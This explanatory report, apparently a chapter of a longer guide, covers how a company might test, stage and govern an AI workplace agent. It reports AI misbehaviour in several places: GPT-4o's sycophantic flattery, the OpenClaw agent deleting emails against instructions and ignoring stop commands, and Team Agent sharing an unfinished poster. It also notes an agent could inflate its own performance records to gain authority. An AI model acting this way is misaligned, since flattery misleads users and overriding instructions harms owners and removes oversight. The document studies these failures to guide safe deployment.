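Asking whether people like the agent is not enough. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version became *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compared it with the existing version, seemed to like it.

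Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust users' response. That response was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because flattery can make people like a model more. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes made the problem worse.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, noticed a problem by Sunday, April 27, and began withdrawing the update the next day. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when an A/B test looks good. The made-up company could make the same mistake if it only asked people to rate each reminder. They might prefer an agent that never mentions overdue work, even though mentioning it is the agent's job.

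### Five weeks with student teams

The result can also depend on when the company measures it. In the experiment by Nixon and colleagues, 48 students from 17 teams chatted with an AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly gave nine teams an agent that challenged quick agreement and the other eight an agent that encouraged quieter members to contribute. After each session, the students rated how well their team had combined ideas, built on each other's suggestions and dealt with disagreements.

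Teams with the encouraging agent rated their collaboration lower at first but higher by the last session. To see whether chance could explain this reversal, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the two agent roles among the teams 10,000 times. Only about 1.5% of the shuffles produced a pattern as strong as the real one. This method treats each team as a single unit, so the company could also use it to compare its canary teams with the others.

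Students nevertheless rated the encouraging agent less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". A company choosing between these agents after one week would have preferred the challenging one for both collaboration and helpfulness. After five weeks, it would have had to decide which of the two mattered more.

The encouraging agent may not have caused the improvement by doing its job well. The teams that found their agent less helpful improved the most, so they may have grown closer by putting up with it. Because every team had an agent, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. The researchers also changed both agents after the first session, excluded a later session because of a technical fault, and noticed the reversal in the same data they used to test it.

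### When to stop and when to widen

The company should write down its stopping rule before the canary starts. For example, it could suspend any type of action that causes even one disclosure. If needless reminders increase, it could suspend reminders until someone has found the cause. The rule should also name a person who can switch off the agent without calling a meeting.

Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If the company tests for a difference every week for ten weeks, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference at least once when none exists. A false alarm that pauses the agent does little harm. But ten chances to find an apparent benefit would make it too easy to justify a wider rollout, so the company should stop early if it finds harm and widen the rollout only on the planned date.

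A canary rollout with no harmful messages may have been too short to reveal a problem. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and failures are independent, the chance that 500 messages include no harmful ones is 0.999 to the power 500, or 61%. A four-team canary sending a total of 20 messages a day would take five working weeks to send 500.

Harmful messages that come in bursts are even easier to miss. Suppose that once in every 10,000 messages, an outsider is in a channel and ten of the agent's answers in a row disclose information to them. The average is still one harmful message in 1,000, but there is now about a 95% chance that 500 messages will include none.

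The table shows one possible series of steps and when the company is likely to discover such a fault. The last column assumes that failures occur independently, at a rate of one in 1,000.

| Step | Working days | Messages | Chance of at least one harmful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 teams | 25 | 500 | 39% |
| 10 teams | 20 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 teams | 20 | 2,000 | 86% |
| All 40 teams | 20 | 4,000 | 98% |

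The company will probably get through the first step without seeing the fault, so it should keep reading messages and applying its stopping rule as it adds teams. Adding teams also creates new situations, such as two teams' agents reminding the same person about the same document. How many messages with no observed fault would justify live authority is a separate statistical question.

Each step should add either teams or an action class, not both. If complaints rise after ten teams get the agent and it also starts booking meetings, the company won't know which change to reverse. The agent should also stay the same between steps, because a new model or set of instructions would make the earlier steps less informative. GitHub recommends moving the same workflow from testing to live use.

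### A small inbox and a large one

A test can be too small in ways other than the number of people. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried it on a test inbox for weeks before letting it read her real one in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent shortens its record of earlier work to make room for more, and that this lost her instruction. She told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

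Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete emails. Yue gave the explanation in her own posts. She had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one.

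Yue required a form of approval, but only through an instruction that the agent could lose. Separate software should hold each draft until a reviewer accepts it, and the off switch should work even if the agent ignores messages. The company should test both before the agent contacts anyone.

The first canary should also include at least one team with a large, busy channel. If four of the 40 teams have such a channel and the company picks four teams at random, there is a 64% chance that it will pick none of those four. It could instead pick one team at random from those four and three from the other 36.

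### After a rollback

A *rollback* withdraws the agent or returns it to an earlier version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back GPT-4o, partly to avoid causing new problems. If the made-up company's rollback took as long, its agent could send another 20 messages in a four-team canary, or 200 across the whole company.

Switching off the agent doesn't undo what it has already sent. Its meetings stay in people's calendars, its documents stay shared, and colleagues may be relying on a false answer. The company therefore needs a record of every action, so staff can cancel the meetings, withdraw access to the documents and contact the people affected.

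Someone who knows what happened should speak to those people, usually in private. If the agent has told a channel that a supplier is short of money, a correction posted there could spread the news to members who missed the first message.

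## Consent and privacy of the people tested on

Colleagues who get messages from an agent being tested are subjects of an experiment, even if nobody describes the test that way. In replay and shadow mode, colleagues get no messages from the agent, but the tests use messages they wrote to each other. Before each kind of test, the made-up company has to decide whom to ask for consent and what to do when some refuse.

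### Team Agent's consent rules

Before Google added Team Agent to a team, every member signed an opt-in agreement. A team administrator then chose which shared folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default, and members could adjust its access to individual files as they would for a colleague. Teams could also use an allow list to limit the agent's unprompted private messages to people who had agreed to get them. Anyone could hide a message, document or bug from the agent by adding the tag #NoAgent. The agent kept private conversations out of its group chats, and a team could stop using the agent by removing it from the chat.

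These rules didn't always work as intended. One participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from the agent. Another felt that it had been "thrust upon us", despite the signed agreements. Qadri and colleagues point out that much depends on how an administrator sets up the allow list and explains it. The made-up company could reduce this problem by asking for consent again when it matters, for example by giving each person a link in their first private reminder to stop further ones.

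The tag depends on people recognising in advance what they need to hide. The person whose unfinished poster Team Agent posted could have tagged it, but only if they had foreseen that the agent might share it. Tags also don't help when a test replays old messages, because people wrote those messages before the agent existed.

People who agree to an agent in one channel haven't necessarily agreed to it in others. Some teams used a single Team Agent, with one memory, in several channels. One participant worried that what it learned among 20 people could reach a channel of 1,500.

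### What refusals do to the evidence

Suppose 60% of the made-up company's staff agree to a trial of private reminders, and 10% of these volunteers resent the reminders they get. If 40% of the people who declined would have resented them, the share of all staff who would resent the reminders is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. But the company can't observe how the people who declined would have reacted. Without assumptions about them, it knows only that the share is between 6% (if none of them would have resented the reminders) and 46% (if all of them would have).

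Randomly choosing which volunteers get the agent makes the comparison among them fair, but it doesn't show how the agent would affect anyone else. That matters a great deal if the company later switches the agent on for everyone, but less if it keeps private reminders voluntary, since the people who get them will then resemble the people it tested.

Having a choice may also make people more patient. At Google, people who felt they had a say in adopting the agent tended to treat its mistakes as part of the experiment, while those who felt it had been imposed on them were less tolerant of them. If the company later made the agent compulsory, some of the volunteers might turn against it.

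Refusals are harder to respect in a shared channel, because one person's refusal rules out the whole team. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten members of a team will agree only 35% of the time, so about 14 of the 40 teams could take part. People on the same team probably influence each other, which would leave more teams in which everyone agrees, but those would be the most enthusiastic teams.

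For a replay, the company could keep the whole team and delete the messages of anyone who refused. If Tom refused, the thread about the supplier's contract would keep Maya's question but lose his answer, and the agent would propose reminders about a question he had already answered. Every other thread he wrote in would have a similar gap. Replacing each deleted message with a blank marker would show the agent that somebody had replied, but not whether the reply settled the matter.

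Dropping every thread that includes someone who refused avoids these gaps but distorts the sample. If each person has the same 90% chance of agreeing, 81% of threads between two people would remain, compared with 59% of those among five. The replay would then contain too few large discussions, where a disclosure reaches the most people.

### Experiments without consent

Some researchers have avoided refusals by not asking people whether they would take part. In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users, in which it hid some of their friends' positive or negative posts from their news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. The paper treated users'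 acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask for arguments against their own opinions. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harm, that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

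The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the researchers also began tailoring replies to guesses about users' age, race and politics without seeking new approval. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

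Critics objected to research without consent even when the risk was low. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in research is a service, so people are entitled to know about even small risks. The forum's moderators would not accept the manipulation of members, but they were willing to provide data to researchers who asked first. They contrasted the Zurich study with one in which OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on members.

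By the moderators' standard, a replay is much easier to justify than a live test. But people can object even when researchers only read what they wrote. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted after the community they had studied complained. The community's posts were public, but a company's channels usually are not.

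### Is an untested rollout also an experiment?

People sometimes object to an experiment that compares two options even when they would accept either option alone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) showed this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director reminds doctors of safety precautions either by printing them on their badges or by hanging up posters. Participants generally found each policy acceptable, but many disapproved when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better.

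Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may assume an expert already knows the answer, which makes a test seem unnecessary. Unequal treatment can't be the whole explanation, because the objections persisted when every option treated people unequally and at random. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disputed how general the effect is. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than the worst policy being compared.

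Meyer had earlier used such cases to defend testing by companies. She argued that a company that introduces an untested policy for everyone is also experimenting on people, but learns much less because it has no comparison group. This is a good reason for the made-up company to compare reminders sent at nine with reminders sent at two, if it would be free to choose either time for everyone. It is also a reason to start with a canary of four teams rather than roll out to all 40 at once, because the canary exposes a tenth as many people to the same unknown risk.

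The argument doesn't excuse the Zurich study, because few people would accept pretending to be a rape victim as normal behavior on a forum. It also works only if the company would otherwise have introduced the agent untested, and usually the company could decide not to introduce it at all.

Employers routinely introduce new software without asking for consent, which makes the argument look stronger at work than on Facebook. But in a test, somebody often records and grades how individual employees react, which ordinary software doesn't involve. An employee also can't leave as easily as a Facebook user and may agree only because refusing could annoy a manager. Such agreement is poor evidence that the person accepts the risk, so the company also needs safeguards for people who felt unable to refuse. It could promise never to use test records in appraisals, and let people stop private reminders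 through a setting that their manager can't see.

Someone outside the management line should collect the refusals. Even then, if nine members of a ten-person team mention that they agreed and the team never gets the agent, everyone will know who refused. The company could avoid this by leaving out some willing teams at random, as a canary with a comparison group requires anyway, and announcing in advance that it will do so.

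Some tests need some secrecy. Reviewers can't know which bad drafts the company has planted, and recipients can't know which reminders it has withheld. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested, based on the work of the philosopher Sissela Bok, asking people to consent to the type of secret instead of its details. The company could tell reviewers that it will plant some drafts during the next three months, without saying when or what they will contain, and let reviewers decline to take part.

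### When EU law requires consent or notice

The European Union's AI Act requires consent only for some live tests of high-risk systems. The workplace systems that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk include those intended for hiring, for decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of employment, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour.

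An agent that only answers questions and books meetings would probably not be high-risk. The follow-up agent could become high-risk if the company intended it to give tasks to whoever usually responds fastest, or to send managers a list of people who ignore reminders. Team Agent's private feedback on how people wrote to each other is closer to being high-risk, because the agent has to judge their behaviour at work. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people. An agent that remembers which colleagues respond best to pressure may be profiling them.

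The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before a provider puts them on the market or into service. A *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, so the made-up company would be one if it built the agent for its own use. It would need to submit a testing plan to the national authority and get approval. Where national law allows it, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The company would also have to register the test, which could last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

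Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires freely given, informed consent from participants before such a test begins. They must be told its purpose, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. They may refuse or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The provider must date and document the consent and give each person a copy.

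Once a high-risk system is in ordinary use, Article 26 requires notice instead of consent. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this duty but left the rules on testing where they were:

| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
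| Article 50(1) | Providers design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable way | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market before August 2 |
| Articles 60 and 61 | Providers get approval and consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems before launch | August 2, 2026 |
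| Article 26(7) | Employers notify workers before using a high-risk system at work | December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III |

The Act therefore treats experiments more strictly than ordinary use, much as Meyer's participants did. One reason is that a system in testing hasn't yet been shown to meet the Act's requirements. But those requirements don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so for now a provider needs consent for a formal test before launch, while an employer doesn't have to give notice under Article 26 after launch. It is also uncertain how strictly Article 60 applies until then, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

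Employers may also have existing duties to inform or consult workers and their representatives about decisions to use AI. According to *Recital 92* of the EU AI Act, the Act doesn't replace those duties.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it limits how the company can design a test. The company might want to give the agent an invented employee's name to find out whether people respond differently to a human and a program. An agent built to do this would break the requirement to disclose that it is AI, unless people could easily tell. It is less clear whether the requirement applies when a colleague approves the agent's drafts, because the recipient is dealing with a person who chose to send the message.

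### Reusing employees' messages

A company may also break the law by reading messages for a test, even if its agent never writes to anyone. The Omnibus left the European Union's rules on personal data and confidential communications in force, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether testing an agent is compatible with running a chat service depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, what the messages contain, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards protect them.

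The company also needs a legal basis for the test. European data-protection authorities doubt that consent can provide one at work, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. The company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must weigh them against the interests of its staff, who have a right to object. It can still ask people for permission and respect their refusals without using consent as its legal basis. It needs a further justification to use messages that reveal someone's health, religion or trade union membership. A team's archive will almost certainly contain some, if only because people explain why they are off sick.

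Replacing names with invented ones reduces the risk, but the GDPR still applies to the messages if someone can work out who wrote them. In a team of ten, a reference to the person who handles the supplier's contract may be enough to identify them. Testers can also create new personal data by drawing conclusions about people from their messages. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that after the Zurich experiment, the canton's data-protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users.

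An employer's right to read what people write in its chat service has limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had monitored his messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. Although the employer had banned personal use, the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether it had told him beforehand about the monitoring and its extent, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

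A company can give advance notice more easily for shadow mode than for replay. It can announce a starting date and let people decide what to write after it. People who wrote the old messages used in replay had no such choice, and some of them may have left the company. But people who know about a test may write more cautiously, as some of Google's staff did around Team Agent, so a short shadow run might contain unusually few sensitive conversations.

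The company should copy only the channels and dates it needs for the test, leave out private messages unless everyone in the conversation has agreed, and delete the copies afterwards. The best people to grade the agent's messages are those who know the team, but they are also the people colleagues may most want to keep private remarks from. Each grader should therefore see only channels they already belong to, even though this means nobody can grade the whole sample.

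## How much evidence justifies live authority

Suppose the follow-up agent finishes its canary rollout without sending a harmful message. The company must then decide whether the agent may write to every team without approval. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, and how much evidence the company needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### What a clean record proves

If messages turn out harmful independently of each other, each with probability *p*, the chance that *n* messages include no harmful one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

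(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 500 clean messages, the upper limit on the rate of bad messages is 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean messages, which takes 150 working days at 200 a day. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the company can't tell from the record.

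The 3 in the formula assumes 95% confidence, a record with no harmful messages, and a company that would notice any that occurred. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), apply the same calculation to self-driving cars and mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would turn 3/*n* into 0.7/*n*. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6/*n*. If the company would notice only 60% of harmful messages, the 95% limit rises to 5/*n*. If it would notice all of them and the record contains one, the 95% limit is about 4.7/*n*, provided nobody changes the agent afterwards.

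Messages to the same team are also not independent. Suppose the agent sends 4,000 messages to 20 teams, 200 to each, and results within a team have a correlation of 0.05. Correcting for the design effect reduces these to the equivalent of about 365 independent messages and raises the upper limit from 0.075% to about 0.8%.

This correction is approximate because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, whereas the chance of a clean record also depends on how the risk is spread across teams. If only some teams are at risk, and roughly 6% of the messages they get are harmful, an exact calculation also gives a limit of 0.8%. If the risk varies more gradually between teams (following a beta distribution), the exact limit is about 0.3%. The company can't tell from a clean record which pattern applies, or whether 0.05 is the right correlation, because every result in it is the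 same. It could estimate the correlation from more common mistakes, such as needless reminders, and assume that harmful messages cluster at least as much.

However long the canary lasts, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of teams divided by the correlation. That limit is 400 for 20 teams and 800 for all 40, so by this calculation, even with all 40 teams, the company could never show that the rate is below about 1 in 270. The limit is too strict for teams that already have the agent, since the company can see from their records what the agent does there, but those teams keep changing as they take on new projects and members.

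Under cautious assumptions, a longer record without failures can reduce confidence in the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows this for an assessor who is unsure both how often the software fails and how strongly each result depends on the last. A very long run of successes could come from reliable software, or from slightly unreliable software whose successes arrive in long runs.

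### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating from the improvement would still take far too long. For one program, they estimated that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed.

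The follow-up agent's target is modest by comparison. At 200 messages per eight-hour day, one harmful message in 10,000 is one every 400 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. They also found that testing is feasible for systems that act rarely but run quickly in a test. A replay has some of this advantage, because the agent can write a month's messages much faster than it would send them. But someone still has to judge each message, and colleagues can't react faster than normal.

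Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a failure-free period implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance of a further period *t* without failure, after a period *t*₀ without one, is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If messages are treated as independent, then after 4,000 clean ones the next 4,000 have a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next 16,000 have a 20% chance. For a 95% chance that all 50,000 messages in a year will be clean, the company would first need 950,000 clean ones.

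They also stress that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in, so the company can't assume that one with a clean record in engineering teams will be as reliable with the people who handle redundancies.

Measuring a rate takes even more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, if the rate were similar to that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars would need some 400 years to drive that far. For an agent that causes harm once in 10,000 messages, the same precision would take 960,000 messages, or about 19 years at this company.

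A larger fleet gathers evidence faster. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour each working day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. An agent's vendor could likewise collect 960,000 messages in a week by pooling results from 1,000 similar companies. But those companies would have different teams and documents, and the vendor would hear only about harm that somebody noticed and reported.

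### Using what earlier tests showed

The 3/*n* limit leaves out what the company learned before the canary. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor already believes about the rate, and update the distribution as results come in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that a complete prior is hard to specify in practice. An assessor may be able to state only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some value. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the least favourable prior that fits this partial belief.

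Suppose the company estimates a disclosure rate of 1 in 50,000 from its replay. Williams and colleagues found that their replay forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, so the company multiplies its estimate by five, to 1 in 10,000. Some of their forecasts were much further off, so the company is only 80% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

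The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability on exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean independent messages, the odds that the rate is acceptable are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^*n*

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 1,730 messages, compared with 3,000 under the simple limit. If the company had started only 50% confident, it would have needed about 3,270, so a prior that weak would not have reduced the number of messages required.

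The vendor's reputation is weak grounds for a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the next attempt's chance of success at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Three good products therefore justify only 80% confidence in the fourth, provided it is similar.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a conservative method for staged rollouts called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of avoiding failure over a limited period ahead. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case predictions of this kind in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Before adding ten teams, the made-up company therefore needs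 enough confidence in its agent's safety over the next 20 days, rather than over years, because it will have more evidence by the end of that period.

### Trying the same situation many times

A language model's output varies by chance, so an agent that handles a thread well once may still disclose something it shouldn't in one attempt in 500. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a certain behaviour. They measured this probability for a sample of queries, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and extended the curve to predict the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

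Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same source.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer attempts. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it, as in off-policy evaluation. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which the made-up company probably lacks.

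The same researchers found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The company should therefore vary the wording of a risky thread as well as repeat it, because a thousand attempts at one thread show only how the agent handles that thread.

### Comparing the benefit with the possible harm

A company doesn't need the same evidence for every action. Let B be the benefit of sending one message without approval, C the average cost of a harmful message, and U the upper limit on the rate of harmful messages. The company can grant live authority for an action class if

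B > U × C

Suppose that skipping approval saves a reviewer 2 minutes per message and that a harmful message takes 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of work to put right. The time saved equals the expected time lost when 2 in 6,000 messages, or 1 in 3,000, are harmful. To get an upper limit that low on the rate of harmful messages, the company needs about 9,000 independent messages, none of them harmful.

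If reviewers would have missed 40% of harmful messages, ending approval adds only the 60% they would have caught. The break-even rate is then 1 in 1,800, and 5,400 messages are enough. The company can estimate the share reviewers miss by planting harmful drafts among those they check.

Evidence from one class of message shouldn't count toward another. If the agent's 200 daily messages consist of 80 answers, 80 private reminders, 30 meeting invitations and 10 shared documents, collecting 9,000 shared documents would take 900 working days, even if they were all independent.

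The rule depends on an accurate estimate of C. Most harmful messages may waste an hour while one in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, and a company that has never had the lawsuit will set C too low. The benefit and the harm also go to different people. Reviewers save two minutes each time, but the harm may fall on a colleague whose illness the agent has revealed. A company may reasonably decide that no amount of saved time justifies some harms, and keep the agent away from the information that would make them possible.

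### Making mistakes cheaper

The company's teams can't supply 9,000 effectively independent messages if the correlation is anywhere near 0.05. Reducing the damage from a mistake is therefore more promising than waiting for a longer record. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend designing the surroundings of safety-critical software so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

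The table continues the example of 2 minutes saved and 100 hours lost. The rates are those before the safeguard takes effect.

| Safeguard | Break-even rate | Clean independent messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| A delay before sending, during which a check stops half of the harmful messages | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 |
| A rate limit that ends bursts of ten harmful messages after two | 1 in 600 | 1,800 |
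| Corrections that reduce the average cost to 10 hours | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| The delay and the corrections together | 1 in 150 | 450 |

The amount of evidence needed depends most on how easily a message can be undone, and some messages can be designed to be easier to undo. An invitation marked as tentative commits nobody, and a link to a document is easier to withdraw than a copy of its text.

A delay helps only if a person or an automated check examines the message during that time, and it makes urgent answers less useful. A rate limit doesn't prevent isolated mistakes, and it helps less when the first message in a burst does most of the damage, as when a single post exposes a secret. The company should also avoid counting a safeguard twice, because if a canary ran with a delay, the delay has already made its record cleaner.

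### Earned authority, early release and permanent approval

Several people who spoke to Qadri and colleagues thought that an agent should earn its freedom, and one complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Another team gave the agent only low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where members could correct its mistakes. This approach makes statistical sense because the company collects its first evidence where errors do little harm. But success at easy tasks is a poorer guide to how an agent will handle other work than to how a new employee will. One participant observed that agents can be very good at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong".

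Developers give coding agents more freedom over time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Part of the difference may be because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it.

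This evidence applies poorly to messages. A developer can interrupt a coding agent halfway through a job, but a message has its effect as soon as somebody reads it. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public API as irreversible, giving the example of an email sent to a customer. Much of the follow-up agent's work consists of sending such messages. Anthropic's analysis gave automatic meeting reminders a low risk score, 1.7 out of 10, but Claude assigned the scores without data on how recipients reacted.

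Supporters of early release with monitoring can argue that some things can be learned only after release, such as whether colleagues stop helping each other. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't provide systematic assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends runtime monitoring for agents that plan as they go. Waiting also leaves teams without a useful tool.

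This approach exposes colleagues to the agent's early mistakes, and monitoring protects them only if it catches a mistake before the message arrives. The survey describes a monitor for self-driving cars that gave warnings almost 16 seconds ahead. A similar warning about a message would help only if the software had not yet sent it. Early release is therefore easiest to defend for actions that can be undone and that take effect after a delay.

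Others want people to keep some tasks permanently, as some of Google's staff did with personal feedback. There is also a statistical argument for permanent approval of rare and serious actions, because the company will never collect enough evidence to stop asking for it. The usual objection is that people approve too readily, as most testers did when Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into their work. Fatigue is unlikely to be a problem here, because ten documents a day across 40 teams is one per team every four days. Reviewing them all takes 20 minutes a day, so permanent approval would take little of the company's time.

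Earned authority and permanent approval are compatible if the company fixes the limits beforehand. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that good performance should widen an agent's authority only up to "a bound that no performance can move". One reason is that an agent can produce some of the evidence in its own favour. If the follow-up agent recorded which of its reminders had succeeded, and a high score gave it more authority, it would be grading its own performance. The scores should come from graders and recipients instead.

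### When old evidence stops counting

A clean record applies to the version of the agent that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only a long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Agents change more often than aircraft software does. A vendor may replace the model, an administrator may edit the instructions, and the agent may add to its memory every day.

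One simple way to allow for a change is to count each old message as a fraction *w* of a new one:

U ≈ 3 / (*n*_new + *w* × *n*_old)

*w* is 1 if the change can't affect the agent's conduct and 0 if the old record no longer applies at all. Nobody can measure *w* directly, but the company can replay the same prefixes with both versions and choose a low value if they often behave differently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions more formal methods, some of which require the assessor to justify assuming that the change was an improvement.

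Zhang and Zhang list kinds of change that can make a grant of authority out of date, even if the agent stays within its permissions. Several apply to the follow-up agent:

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model, new instructions or new lessons in memory | The agent may choose differently in the same situation | Repeat the replay, then return to approved drafts for a time |
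| New tool or wider access | It can cause effects that it could not cause before | Keep the old permissions until tests cover the new ones |
| Passing work to another agent | Nobody tested the second agent | Give the second agent only the access its task needs |
| Moving from drafting to sending | The agent is the same, but nobody can stop its mistakes | Treat sending as a separate grant |

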